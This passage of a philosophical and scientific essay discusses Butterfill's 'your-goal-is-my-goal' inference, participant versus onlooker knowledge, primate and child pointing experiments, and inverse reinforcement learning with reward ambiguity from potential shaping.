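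He can use what he has learned when he is only watching. Suppose the next day he sees someone across the street tip a similar pram beside a bus. He now thinks the probability that someone who wanted to get the pram on board would tip it is about 0.40, up from 0.1. If he starts with equal probabilities for the two goals, he will end up with about 0.40 for "onto the bus", compared with the 0.14 he would have reached the day before.

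He may also learn something false, because tipping the pram may be useless if the stranger was only pretending to help, or was sincere but clumsy. His probability of 0.56 allows a substantial chance of this, and he should revise it when he sees whether the pram gets onto the bus.

### Shifting the burden to the partner

Butterfill imagines using the same approach to teach a young child, Ayesha, what a new tool is for when we can't easily explain it to her. We get her interested in an outcome that requires the tool. When she starts trying to achieve it, we signal that we are going to act jointly with her, and then we use the tool. Ayesha can't see how our action could bring the outcome about. But she knows what she is trying to do and that we are joining in, so she can work out the goal of our action.

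We are now the ones who have to know how the tool works and what Ayesha wants. Her conclusion will be correct only if we have identified her goal correctly. When an observer simply watches an agent, the agent's beliefs about the observer's goal normally make no difference to her inference. Here her inference depends on those beliefs, though she doesn't have to think about what her partner knows.

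This arrangement works well when the partner knows more than the observer. We understand the tool, and we can be fairly sure of Ayesha's goal because we encouraged her to pursue it. The arrangement works badly when the partner can't easily tell what the observer's goal is. Suppose the apprentice wants to stop her loaf from bursting, but the baker thinks she wants to tell it apart from the others. The baker may cut the loaf to mark it, and the apprentice will think the cut is meant to stop it from bursting.

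The observer must also have the goal already. Your-goal-is-my-goal can help her if she doesn't understand the means, but it can't introduce her to a new goal. If the apprentice has never thought about loaves bursting, she can't conclude that the baker shares her goal of preventing it. This is why we have to interest Ayesha in the outcome before we pick up the tool.

Expecting joint action also helps an observer infer a partner's goal when the two have different beliefs. In Butterfill's example of the two closed boxes, Ayesha wrongly assumed you knew the cat was in the south box, so she took your reach for the north box to mean that you wanted the owl. Now suppose that Ayesha dislikes the owl and wants the cat, and that you signal as you reach for the north box that you are acting jointly with her. She can conclude that you are after the cat without working out what you believe, even though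 you seem to her to be reaching for the wrong box.

But you do need to know what *she* wants. Suppose you wrongly think she wants the owl. You signal that you are going to help, and reach for the south box, where you believe the owl is. Ayesha assumes you know that the cat is in there, so she takes your reach as evidence that you want the cat. She takes your signal as evidence of the same thing, because she wants the cat. The two agree, so she has no reason to suspect that you are trying to get her the owl.

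## Whether a participant can know more than an onlooker

When the stranger smiles at the father and takes hold of his pram, he can infer her goal from his own because she is about to act with him. A woman at a café window may see the same smile and movements. Butterfill argues that the father can still be in a position to know something he couldn't know if he were watching from the window. A participant is an observer whom the agent takes to be a possible partner, and an onlooker is an observer who can evidently only watch. The thesis is that participants can come to know other people's goals in some ways that onlookers can't.

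Butterfill means this to correct philosophical theories of interpretation, which try to explain what evidence justifies ascribing thoughts and actions to other people. He thinks Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett made the most sustained attempts, and that all three use only evidence an onlooker could also have. On their theories, an interpreter behind a one-way mirror can in principle learn as much as one sitting at the table. All three philosophers can accept that taking part is useful in practice, perhaps because it gives a better view, but Butterfill claims that it also makes a difference in principle.

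He suspected that we could make use of the fact that the people we try to understand are often trying to understand us. An onlooker could do this only by thinking about what the other person thinks she thinks, and perhaps about what he thinks she thinks he thinks, which soon becomes too complicated. The father benefits from the stranger's understanding of his goal without having to think about what the stranger thinks.

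### The onlooker's version

The woman at the window has an inference of her own, which Butterfill calls her-goal-is-his-goal. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. She is about to try to do something or other jointly with him.
2. This is the single goal to which his actions will be directed.
3. So that goal will be a goal of her actions too.

"This" stands for a particular outcome, here getting the pram onto the bus. The woman at the window can establish premise 1 from the stranger's expression, roughly as the father does. For premise 2 she has to work out what the father is trying to do, which is easy enough here. She can then tell what the stranger's goal is, even if tipping the pram makes no sense to her.

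An onlooker who understands joint action can also get around the problem of opaque means. This supports part of Butterfill's view even if his thesis about participants is wrong. Even from behind the one-way mirror, an onlooker can use evidence about who is about to act with whom to infer people's goals, and a theory of interpretation should allow for this.

### Schönherr's objection and the reply

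Schönherr concludes from the onlooker's version that participants have no "principled privilege". If the father can know what his helper intends, so can someone who watches the two of them. Schönherr grants that the father will usually care more about the answer and pay closer attention. He also doubts that the line between taking part and watching is sharp enough to support a theory. For example, a boy plotting with his brother against their sister might watch her for a few seconds, talk to her for a minute, and then return to his brother and watch her again.

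But the objection is conditional, because Schönherr writes that the onlooker can know the helper's intentions "given she knows my intentions". Butterfill had already answered this point. The father's premise 2 is about his own goal, while the onlooker's is about someone else's. In some cases, a person surely knows what she is trying to do but couldn't have identified the goal from seeing somebody else make the same movements.

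A participant can sometimes infer a goal that an onlooker can't. Suppose a baker's apprentice has had her loaves burst all week, and she is prodding one more or less at random in the hope that something will help. The baker, who has seen the burst loaves, smiles, comes over and cuts the dough. The apprentice can take the smile as a sign that they share a goal, and because she knows her own, she can infer the baker's. If she had been watching another apprentice prod a loaf, she wouldn't have known what he was trying to do. She could have inferred from the baker's smile that the two of them shared a goal, but not which one.

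To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the smile makes it 0.95 probable that the baker is adopting the apprentice's goal, whatever it is. The apprentice is sure of her own goal, so by this route she can be 0.95 confident that the baker wants to prevent bursting. An onlooker who thinks the prodding is as likely to be for decoration as for preventing bursting gets only 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48.

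### Two cases that test the reply

Suppose a customer has overheard the apprentice say that she would do anything to stop her loaves from bursting. If the customer is 98% sure that the prodding is meant to prevent this, the customer reaches 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. The apprentice's advantage almost disappears, even though the customer has not taken part.

An onlooker can even know more than a participant. Suppose a man walks into the kitchen to fetch the scissors and forgets what he came for. His wife, who knows, starts moving the fruit bowl, which is standing on them. Their daughter, who is looking on, heard him say that he needed the scissors, so she can infer what her mother is after. The man is the participant, but he can't infer this because he has forgotten his own goal, even if he isn't about to change it.

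Participants don't always know more than onlookers, and an onlooker could in principle reach any conclusion about goals that a participant could. But a participant usually gets premise 2 without having to infer it from anyone's behaviour. She can also help keep it true by sticking to her plan, whereas an onlooker has to predict whether she will. Being a participant helps most when the means are opaque, because behaviour is then a poor guide to goals.

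Schönherr is right if "in principle" means that we may give the onlooker any information we like. But by that standard, someone inside a locked room is no better placed to know what is in it than someone outside, since we could always tell the person outside. Butterfill asks what the same observer would lose by changing from participant to onlooker, and the apprentice would lose a good deal.

What the apprentice knows about herself is evidence about the baker only because the baker is joining in. Her advantage therefore depends on interaction, though a critic might still attribute it to self-knowledge alone. The customer also knows her own mind, but knowing that she wants a baguette doesn't help her work out why the baker is cutting the dough.

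### When the agent is wrong about her partner

Butterfill extends his thesis to observers who only appear to the agent to be possible partners. Two people, for example, are playing an online game in which they have to get through a gate. He has been hammering at it for some time when his controller dies, without either of them noticing. Her character turns to his, waves, and starts stacking crates. He doesn't know how crates would help, but he can infer that she is stacking them to get through the gate, even though he can no longer do anything in the game.

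If he then notices that the controller is dead, his actions won't be directed at anything in the game, so premise 2 needs a slight change to refer to the goal he would pursue if he could.

Suppose instead that his controller works but she believes he has logged off. He could join in at any moment, but she isn't trying to act with him, so he can't use the inference. The inference depends on her expecting to act with him, and his actual ability to act makes no difference by itself. Such expectations still usually come from real interaction, which also helps to make them accurate, since she learned what he wanted by seeing him hammer at the gate. Butterfill concentrates on real partners when he speculates about development because young children probably can't contrive or exploit a false appearance.

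In *Beyond ‘Interaction’*, Schönherr and Westra draw a similar conclusion from brain imaging. In a study by Cavallo and colleagues, people in a scanner could see a collaborator in a mirror. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that researchers associate with understanding other people, was more active when the two looked at each other. Knowing that the collaborator was looking at her was enough to produce this activity in the person in the scanner, even without actual eye contact. Schönherr and Westra infer that, at least in studies of gaze, believing that one is interacting matters more than actually interacting.

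The parallel with the game is only partial, because the observer's own belief made the difference in the scanner, while in the game the other player's belief does. If the observer only imagines that the other player is joining in, he will draw the same conclusion about the crates, but he won't know that it is true, even if he happens to be right.

### The dispute over interaction

Butterfill's thesis belongs to a larger argument about whether researchers have neglected interaction. The most radical claims come from enactivists, who regard thinking as something an organism does by engaging with its surroundings rather than by building a model of them in its head. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, argue that an interaction can take on a kind of autonomy. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish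 three roles that interaction might play in understanding other people. It might be part of the context, as lighting is when someone does a jigsaw. It might enable the understanding, which would then be impossible without it. Or it might constitute the understanding, as one of the processes that make it up. They think interaction sometimes plays this third role, and can even replace processes inside individuals.

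In *The interactive brain hypothesis*, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2012) go further. They hypothesize that interaction enables and helps to constitute the brain mechanisms for understanding people, even when someone is only watching. If they are right, the woman at the café window depends on skills she acquired by interacting with others, though she would still have to find out what the father wants.

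The enactivists' main example is an experiment by Auvray and colleagues. Two blindfolded people each used a computer mouse to move a sensor along the same virtual line, and felt a tap whenever it met the other person's sensor, a "shadow" that copied that sensor's movements at a fixed distance, or an object that stayed still. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person. About 66% of clicks were on the other person's sensor and 23% on the shadow, although all three felt the same.

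Neither player could tell a person from a shadow. Schönherr attributes their success to a tendency to turn back when they felt a tap, which is a simpler explanation than recognition by the interaction itself. When two sensors met, both players felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting. When a player met a shadow, only that player felt anything, and the shadow moved on. *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research* (Overgaard and Michael, 2015) adds that players were as likely to click at any one meeting with a shadow as at a meeting with the person. The interaction gave them more chances to be right but was not part of how they judged. An electric shock that kept the players close together would also have improved their scores, and nobody would call the shock part of their thinking.

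In a later version, each object had its own sound, and players learned to tell the person from the shadow. Overgaard and Michael accept that interaction seems to be part of the process here. But each player still had to use the sounds, so interaction works together with what goes on in individuals rather than replacing it. Herschbach (2012) similarly prefers to say that social cognition is embedded in interaction.

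Schönherr and Westra object instead that "interaction" lumps together things that can occur separately. A chat at a drinking fountain involves language, two people in the same place, and what they know about each other, but none of these is interactive by itself. In one experiment, people had to say whether a number on a screen lying flat matched one they heard. They were slower and made more mistakes when someone sitting opposite was doing the same task and would have seen a different number, a 9 where they saw a 6. The two weren't interacting, and neither had any reason to care what the other saw.

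The same confusion can affect studies of how infants learn from demonstrations. Matheson and colleagues showed infants odd actions, such as ringing a doorbell with the forehead. At 18 months, infants copied more when the adult addressed them than when she acted alone, but not significantly more than when they watched her demonstrate the action to someone else. At 24 months, copying did not differ significantly among the three conditions. The younger infants may have benefited from seeing communication, whether or not it was meant for them.

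Butterfill's inference holds up fairly well under this scrutiny because it requires an attempt at *joint action*, which is more specific than interaction. Schönherr and Westra define interaction as people mutually and knowingly affecting one another's actions. That definition covers muggings, and a victim who reasoned that the mugger's goal must be the same as hers would be seriously mistaken. The inference doesn't require language, which the noise of the street ruled out, or being in the same place, as the game shows.

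Overgaard and Michael doubt that any claim about the importance of current interaction is both plausible and at odds with existing theories. Current interaction can't be necessary for understanding people in general, since most children of five and over can work out what a character in a story falsely believes. Sometimes it gets in the way. In a heated discussion, a bystander may notice that one participant is sad before the other participant does. They also cite evidence that people recognise joy and anger more readily in a face looking at them, but fear and sadness more readily in one looking away.

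The theories they defend are about mechanisms. Theory theory holds that we understand people by applying general information about minds, and simulation theory holds that we do it by imagining ourselves in their position. Butterfill takes no side, because his thesis is about evidence. A theory theorist could say that the father applies a rule about helpful strangers, and a simulation theorist could say that he imagines offering to help someone. Either way, the father's evidence is the stranger's smile and his knowledge of what he himself is trying to do. So the thesis is compatible with both theories, and brain scans can't refute it directly.

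It also achieves less than Butterfill hoped. His hunch was that when two people try to understand each other, the result should sometimes be something like a meeting of minds. In his later lecture notes, *Your goal is my goal*, he asks whether he has vindicated this hunch and answers "Clearly not." He suspects the problem comes from treating people who understand each other as observers, but says his attempts to investigate this, including a workshop, have made little progress.

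## Experiments on pointing, signs and joint action

Butterfill thinks your-goal-is-my-goal could also let someone who doesn't understand communication respond correctly to a pointing finger. A point is hard to interpret because it helps only an audience that already sees what it is for (the Gricean circle). An observer who could work out the goal of the point from her own goal wouldn't have that problem. The evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes, so it bears on his idea only indirectly.

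### A failed reach and a helpful point

Butterfill's main example is an experiment by Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*. Each chimpanzee had to work out which of two containers hid some food, after either seeing someone try and fail to reach the right container or seeing a human point at it. The outstretched arm looks much the same in both cases, but the chimpanzees reliably found the food only after the failed reach.

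Butterfill says that another chimpanzee was reaching, while Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, say that it was a human competitor. They add that the human who pointed also looked back and forth between the chimpanzee and the container, so the chimpanzees failed despite having another cue besides the pointing.

Herrmann and Tomasello explain the result by the different goals of the two actions. Someone who strains towards a bucket wants what is in it, so the contents are probably worth having. Someone who points is only trying to communicate, and the chimpanzee has to recognise this to learn anything about the food. Apes readily look where a person points, but Herrmann and Tomasello think the apes don't understand that the person is trying to help by informing them.

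*When apes point the finger* puts more weight on motives. It argues that apes don't expect a partner to be cooperative, so they don't care what he is pointing at. Chimpanzees mostly compete over food and rarely tell each other where to find it. This explanation leaves open whether a chimpanzee could understand a helpful message if she expected one.

Butterfill suggests that the chimpanzees must also have been unable or unwilling to use your-goal-is-my-goal. Following the finger to a container gives a chimpanzee no reason to think there is food inside. But if the human had first shown that he was about to act jointly with it, a chimpanzee that wanted the food and used your-goal-is-my-goal would infer that getting the food was a goal of his pointing too. It would then treat the point like a failed reach and choose the right container, even though it had misunderstood the gesture.

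These explanations are compatible, since an ape that never expects cooperation can't know the first premise of the inference. But they differ about what would help. If apes can't understand an attempt to inform, convincing signs of partnership won't change that. Butterfill suggests that such signs could make the pointing gesture useful anyway.

His version also requires the ape to assume that the human knows where the food is, since inferring what the human is after does not give her the location. The chimpanzees presumably assumed this about the one who was reaching. The ape's own goal must also be one that a partner could share, such as uncovering the food, and not just eating it all herself.

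### Gestures that prohibit

Herrmann and Tomasello tested whether apes have the same trouble with a gesture that isn't meant to help. They worked with ten chimpanzees and two bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. Before the test, one experimenter let the apes take pieces of banana they could see, while another pulled the banana away as they approached. Each experimenter then hid banana under one of two cups.

Both experimenters called the ape's name. The friendly one pointed at the correct cup and said "Look here". The unfriendly one held out her palm towards the correct cup and said "No, don't take this one", then turned her back, which gave the ape a chance to steal the food. Most of the apes had ten trials with each experimenter. They chose correctly 56% of the time after the pointing and 69% of the time after the prohibition.

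Herrmann and Tomasello also tested 48 children, using toys instead of food. The table shows whether each group did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

| Group | After a helpful point | After a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 apes | No (p = 0.214) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 24 children aged 18 months | No (p = 0.116) | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| 24 children aged 24 months | Yes (p = 0.001) | No (p = 0.384) |

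A prohibition is a communicative gesture, so the apes' difficulty can't be with all gestures addressed to them. Herrmann and Tomasello conclude that apes have trouble with helpful motives in particular. But this result doesn't count against Butterfill's suggestion. Keepers had forbidden these apes to do things all their lives, so the apes could probably tell that the experimenter wanted to keep them away from the cup, which didn't require sharing a goal with her.

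The apes' failure to use the helpful point is harder for him to explain. The experimenter had been generous, and she called the ape's name and looked at the ape, which might signal readiness to act jointly. He could reply that letting someone take a banana isn't joint action. The apes had reason to think that she would let them eat, but not that she would work with them. A further experiment could test whether they use her point after a warm-up in which they have to pull in a tray of food with her.

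Two chimpanzees, Sandra and Frodo, were right nine times out of ten after the human pointed. Of the other ten apes, nine scored exactly 50% and one scored 43%. Guessing is unlikely to produce so many scores of exactly 50%, because an ape that guesses ten times will get exactly five right only about a quarter of the time. An ape that always went to the same side would score exactly 50%, since the experimenter hid the food equally often on each side. So many of the apes may have ignored the pointing, which fits the idea that they didn't care what the human was offering.

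The younger children resembled the apes less closely than it appears from the table, because their scores after the two gestures didn't differ significantly (p = 0.372). They may also have lost track of the gesture, because the adult left the room after making it. In an earlier study by Behne and colleagues, 18-month-olds could use a point when the adult kept pointing while they searched.

A participant's choice of box doesn't always show what she has inferred. The two-year-olds may have understood the prohibition and obeyed it. One child touched the forbidden box, said "here", and then opened the other one.

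### Problems with testing apes

*Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures* (MacLean and Hare, 2015) reports the opposite pattern. It also describes chimpanzees that had learned to search where a human held a finger within a few centimetres of the food. When the experimenter pointed from a metre away, they no longer reliably followed the pointing. They may have learned to search near a finger without learning what pointing is for.

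The contrast between reaching and pointing might also come from the procedure. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* criticises what is apparently Hare and Tomasello's comparison. In the competitive version, the apes had to open a transparent panel before they could choose a container, and mistakes had worse consequences. This could have prevented hasty choices and made the apes pay more attention. Competition also improved the chimpanzees' performance in Hare and Tomasello's other task, which involved no communication, so at least some of its advantage seems unrelated to understanding gestures.

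*Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* explains whether chimpanzees follow pointing mainly by their attention. It also questions a more encouraging study by Hopkins and colleagues, in which 43% of 138 chimpanzees passed. The experimenter in that study put a finger right next to the target, which may simply have drawn the chimpanzees' attention to it. The 43% also combines three conditions, one of which involved no pointing.

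If the attention account is right, Butterfill's suggestion is harder to test. Apes might follow a point more often after a human has smiled and beckoned because they now see the human as a partner, or just because they are watching more closely.

Apes might also interpret a point as an order. Herrmann and Tomasello raise this possibility for dogs and for apes with a lot of human training. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) tested 32 dogs and 20 chimpanzees by having a human point at whichever of two visible objects she wanted the animal to fetch. Only the dogs seemed to understand. Your-goal-is-my-goal wouldn't have helped the chimpanzees much, because they had to find out which object the human wanted and presumably had no reason of their own to want either.

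*Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?* argues that apes have often followed instructions given by pointing. For example, a young chimpanzee, Gua, closed doors and fetched objects when people pointed and told her to. If apes can treat a point as an order, following it doesn't show that they understood it as information or inferred a shared goal.

A broader difficulty with the claim that apes understand others better when competing is that studies of competition and studies of cooperation often don't test the same abilities. Schmelz and Call (2016) point out in *The psychology of primate cooperation and competition* that research on competition has mostly been about theory of mind (the ability to ascribe mental states) and deception, while research on cooperation has mostly been about collaboration and helping.

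### An engaging face and a replica

Butterfill's other example involves children, who are more likely than apes to expect help. In a 2010 experiment by Leekam, Solomon and Teoh, two- and three-year-olds had to find a reward in one of several closed containers, and an adult held up a replica of the correct container. The three-year-olds did significantly better when the adult had an engaging expression than when her face was neutral.

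Leekam and colleagues consider whether the expression helped the children see that the adult was trying to tell them something. If so, the children understood the replica as a sign meaning "look in the one like this".

In Butterfill's alternative explanation, the children didn't have to understand the replica as a sign. They could see which container it resembled, but the resemblance alone gave them no reason to look there. They took the adult's expression as an offer to act jointly. Since they were trying to find the reward, they inferred that she was trying to find it too, and that she was holding up the replica in order to do so. They would then have treated her action like a failed reach for the matching container. This would be a clear case of inferring a goal despite opaque means, because holding up a model of a box doesn't get anything out of the box.

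We can't tell from the experiment which account is right, since both predict that an engaging face will help. Children might also have taken the expression as a sign that the adult was about to teach them something, or looked longer at a friendly face. They might even have thought that the adult liked the replica, and chosen the matching container because it seemed nice. Herrmann and Tomasello similarly suggest that a prohibition may give a box an emotional significance that lasts until the child chooses.

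The sign and partner accounts make different predictions when the adult says something unrelated to the child's goal. Suppose a child is looking for a ball, and the adult smiles, says "the puppy's asleep", and holds up a replica of one of the boxes. A child who understands the replica as a sign could learn that the puppy is in that box, whereas a child who relies on your-goal-is-my-goal should look there for the ball.

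Butterfill thinks the same pattern could work with single words. A child who wants to know who has her toy hears an adult say "daddy". If she connects the word with her father and thinks the adult is helping her find the toy, she may go to him without understanding that the adult was telling her anything. But she must already connect the word with her father, just as the other children had to see which container the replica resembled. She can use your-goal-is-my-goal to work out why her father is relevant, but not what "daddy" refers to.

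### How adults respond to a partner's movements

Studies of adults examine whether a joint goal changes how people process a partner's movements. People are slower to lift one finger while they watch someone else lift a different one. This could make joint action difficult, because partners often have to make different movements at the same time.

Clarke, McEllin and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Action Goals Reduce Visuomotor Interference Effects from a Partner’s Incongruent Actions*, tested whether a joint goal reduces the interference caused by seeing a partner make a different movement. They showed 72 adults a hand on a screen that lifted one of two fingers. A number indicated whether participants should lift the same finger or the other one. In one block of trials, when participants correctly lifted the other finger, they and the virtual partner jointly flipped a switch and turned on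 two light bulbs. In the other block, the bulbs always stayed off.

Clarke and colleagues expected less interference when there was a joint goal, but found no such difference overall (p = 0.82). Because of an experimenter's mistake, the first 36 participants all did the joint block last, and the researchers then recruited another 36 to do it first. The first group showed less interference in the joint block, and the second group showed more. Clarke and colleagues describe the results as partial support for their hypothesis.

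Both groups showed less interference in their second block, whether or not that block had the joint goal. Practice alone could explain this, so the joint goal may have made no difference. Clarke and colleagues suggest instead that the group that started with the joint goal kept thinking of the task as a joint one after the bulbs stopped working. Giving each person only one version of the task would avoid this problem.

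Other cited results are also mixed. In one study, people played a melody either jointly with a virtual partner or merely alongside one. Whether the partner's movements matched theirs mattered only when they played alongside it. In another, pairs of people drew a line and a circle, and there was more interference when they thought of these as parts of one drawing. So it isn't clear when a joint goal leads people to see a partner's movement as a contribution to the shared outcome.

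In *Taking Apart What Brings Us Together*, Sacheli, Arcangeli and colleagues (2022) studied which abilities people use to coordinate. Each of 58 adults took turns with a partner to make cartoon animals appear on a screen. A participant's big button produced a lion, and the small button a frog. The partner always went first. In the joint task, the participant had to produce the same animal as the partner or a different one. In the control task, the participant was told which animal to produce, so the partner's choice didn't matter.

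The partner's buttons sometimes worked the opposite way, which the experimenters explained in advance. The table gives the average response times.

| Task | Partner's buttons work the same way | Partner's buttons work the opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 780 ms | 898 ms |
| Control | 778 ms | 802 ms |

The reversed buttons slowed people down much more in the joint task. Sacheli and colleagues think people tried to predict the partner's animal from her hand movement, relying on how their own buttons worked. In a separate test, participants saw a picture of a hand moving towards a button and had to say which animal would appear. Those who were better at this slowed down more in the joint task when the buttons were reversed (p = 0.036). Sacheli and colleagues take this as a sign that these people were more engaged in the joint action.

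Scores on a theory of mind test, in which participants spotted social blunders in stories, didn't predict the slowdown, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no correlation. People more inclined to take another person's visual perspective were more affected by the reversed buttons in general, but not specifically in the joint task.

These findings fit Butterfill's view that simple joint action doesn't require much thought about other minds. But they are weak evidence for it, because a skill can be necessary for a task without explaining why some people do it better than others. Participants needed to see the screen, for example, but differences in their eyesight might not have predicted their results. Similarly, healthy adults may all have enough theory of mind for a button game, though infants may not.

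The study also suggests that a joint goal can make a partner's means harder to follow. The participants knew what the partner's buttons did, but the reversal still slowed them down, mainly when they had to coordinate with her. A learner might have a similar problem when she joins in with someone whose unfamiliar tool looks like one she knows. She may be right about her partner's goal but expect the tool to work like the familiar one.

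### What a direct test would need

A direct test of your-goal-is-my-goal would have to independently vary whether the agent seems ready to act jointly, what the observer's own goal is, and whether the means are opaque. The replica experiment varied the adult's expression, but all the children wanted the reward. Clarke et al. and Sacheli et al. varied whether there was a joint task, but they told participants how the task worked.

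Suppose experimenters build a machine that can either release a marble or light a lamp. They get half of the children interested in the marble and half in the lamp. An adult then starts to use an odd-looking tool on the machine but stops before anything happens. Only some of the children have already seen what the tool does.

Before picking up the tool, the adult either offers to join in with the child or does something equally noticeable that isn't an offer, such as calling the child's name and then turning away with a shiver. The experimenters would have to check beforehand that the children looked at the adult for about as long in both cases. If the children use the inference, their views about what the adult was trying to do should follow this pattern:

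| Adult's behaviour | Tool the child doesn't know | Tool the child knows |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to join in | The adult wants what the child wants | The child weighs the offer against what the tool does |
| Gets attention without an offer | No consistent answer | The adult wants what the tool produces |

The crucial prediction (top left) is that when the adult offers to join in and uses an unfamiliar tool, children will think she was after whichever object they want themselves, the marble or the lamp. If her friendliness only made them attentive, there would be no obvious reason for their answers to depend on their own goals. If children assume that everyone wants what they want, their answers should depend on their own goals even without an offer.

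The experimenters would need a good way to find out what the children thought, because a child who wants the marble may say "marble" just because it is on her mind. A better measure might be to have her watch a stranger use the same tool the next day and see whether she looks towards the marble or the lamp. She could pass this test only if she had learned something about the tool, but she might fail it even if she had correctly identified the adult's goal, for example because she thought the adult had picked the wrong tool.

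### From joint action to communication

Butterfill ends by speculating about how children, or our ancestors, might have come to understand each other's minds. In his account, individuals start out able to identify simple goals and act jointly, but don't understand communication. Because they expect a partner to share their goal, they respond correctly to some of the partner's gestures even though they misunderstand them. They then notice that these gestures guide what other people do, and start to use them outside joint action. This leads to early forms of communication and eventually to language, which helps them develop a more sophisticated understanding of minds.

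He calls this a "wild conjecture" and says he has given no reason to accept it. He mentions it to show that such an explanation is coherent. If it were true, children could use gestures without first understanding intentions and beliefs, and learning to use gestures could later help them understand both. Sacheli and colleagues also speculate that experience of simple joint action could help children develop social skills.

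The hardest step to explain may be how a child gets from a useful misunderstanding of pointing to understanding it. A child who thinks that pointing is a kind of failed reach will keep finding toys when adults point to them, so she has no reason to change her mind. She might begin to doubt her interpretation when someone points to things that neither of them is trying to get, such as an aeroplane or a barking dog. But she can't use your-goal-is-my-goal to work out what those gestures are for, so she would need some other way.

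The conjecture may also be unnecessary for explaining how human children come to communicate. If natural pedagogy is right that infants are born prepared to recognise when someone is communicating with them, they don't have to discover communication through joint action. Butterfill's account could still describe how communication evolved, but we would then need to explain how our ancestors came to act jointly before they could communicate.

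## Inferring an agent's rewards when the effects of its actions are unknown

A visitor who has never heard of scoring bread can't tell what the baker wants just by watching the baker cut the dough. Computer scientists have studied a formal version of this problem, in which an observer tries to infer what an agent values from its actions. Their mathematics shows what the observer is missing and what further information would help.

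### States, actions and rewards

The mathematics starts from a Markov decision problem, the kind of model Baker and colleagues used for their simulated planner in a maze. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as an uncut loaf on the counter. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as cutting the loaf or putting it straight into the oven. The transition dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, including the probability that a cut loaf comes out of the oven without cracks.

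A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state and represents what the agent is trying to achieve. A discount factor, written γ, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value, and a reward two steps away counts for 0.81. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, or how probable each action is.

A planner uses the dynamics and the reward function to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from the policy, or from examples of it. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two motives, which were to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward function to work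 with. Ng and Russell also thought that a reward function was often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. Knowing that a baker wants uncracked loaves is useful whichever oven she uses, but a list of everything she does with one oven is little use with another.

Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), put the basic question this way: given a *known* environment and an agent's best policy, can we deduce the reward function? Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's condition for a reward function to fit. If rewards depend only on the state, and the agent chooses action a* in state s, then for every alternative action a:

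Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s′ is a possible next state, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and V(s′) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s′ onward. So the agent's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. This is close to Butterfill's third premise, that no other available action would be a significantly better means to the goal.

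Real agents make mistakes, so many later methods assume only that better actions are more probable. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out a common version:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first line gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Q, the value of taking that action and then carrying on as usual, is the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of what comes next. V is now a smoothed version of the highest Q available in a state. If two actions have Q values of 2 and 0, the agent takes the better one with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.

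To estimate the reward function, the observer looks for the R that maximizes the product of the probabilities of all the actions she has seen. In Bayesian inverse planning, she also considers how probable each reward function was beforehand.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If an agent's reward is 0 whatever it does, every policy is equally good, so a reward function of zeros fits Ng and Russell's condition however the agent behaves. The probabilistic version excludes this answer for an agent with clear preferences, because an agent with those rewards would choose at random. But adding the same number to every reward still doesn't change what the agent does.

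There is also a less obvious ambiguity. An agent's choices depend only on how the values of the available actions *differ*, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. So an observer can't detect a change to the rewards that raises or lowers the value of every action in a state equally. Computer scientists call such a change potential shaping:

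R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can assign any number to each state. Suppose a flat has only a hall and a kitchen, and the agent doesn't care which room it is in, so R is always 0. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. R′ then gives 9 for going from the hall into the kitchen, −1 for each step the agent stays there, and −10 for leaving.

An agent with R′ behaves exactly like one that doesn't care about kitchens, even though R′ seems to strongly reward entering them. If the agent enters a kitchen and stays forever, it gets 9 followed by an endless series of −1s, which are worth −9 after discounting, so its total is 0. If it enters and leaves immediately, its total is 9 − 0.9 × 10, which is also 0.

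*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under the probabilistic model and with fixed dynamics, potential shaping is the only ambiguity, apart from rewards for situations that never arise. More observations of the same kind don't remove this ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), assuming that rewards depend only on the state sometimes removes it. In the flat, this assumption would exclude R′, which scores staying in the kitchen differently from leaving it. But the assumption would be wrong for people who dance or perform rituals, since they care about the movements themselves.

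The ambiguity is harmless as long as the flat stays the same. But suppose someone builds a robot to pursue R′, which gives a reward of 9 for opening the hall door, and puts it in a flat where that door opens onto a brick wall. The robot gets 9 every time it tries the door and never receives the penalty for being in the kitchen, so it keeps trying the door forever.

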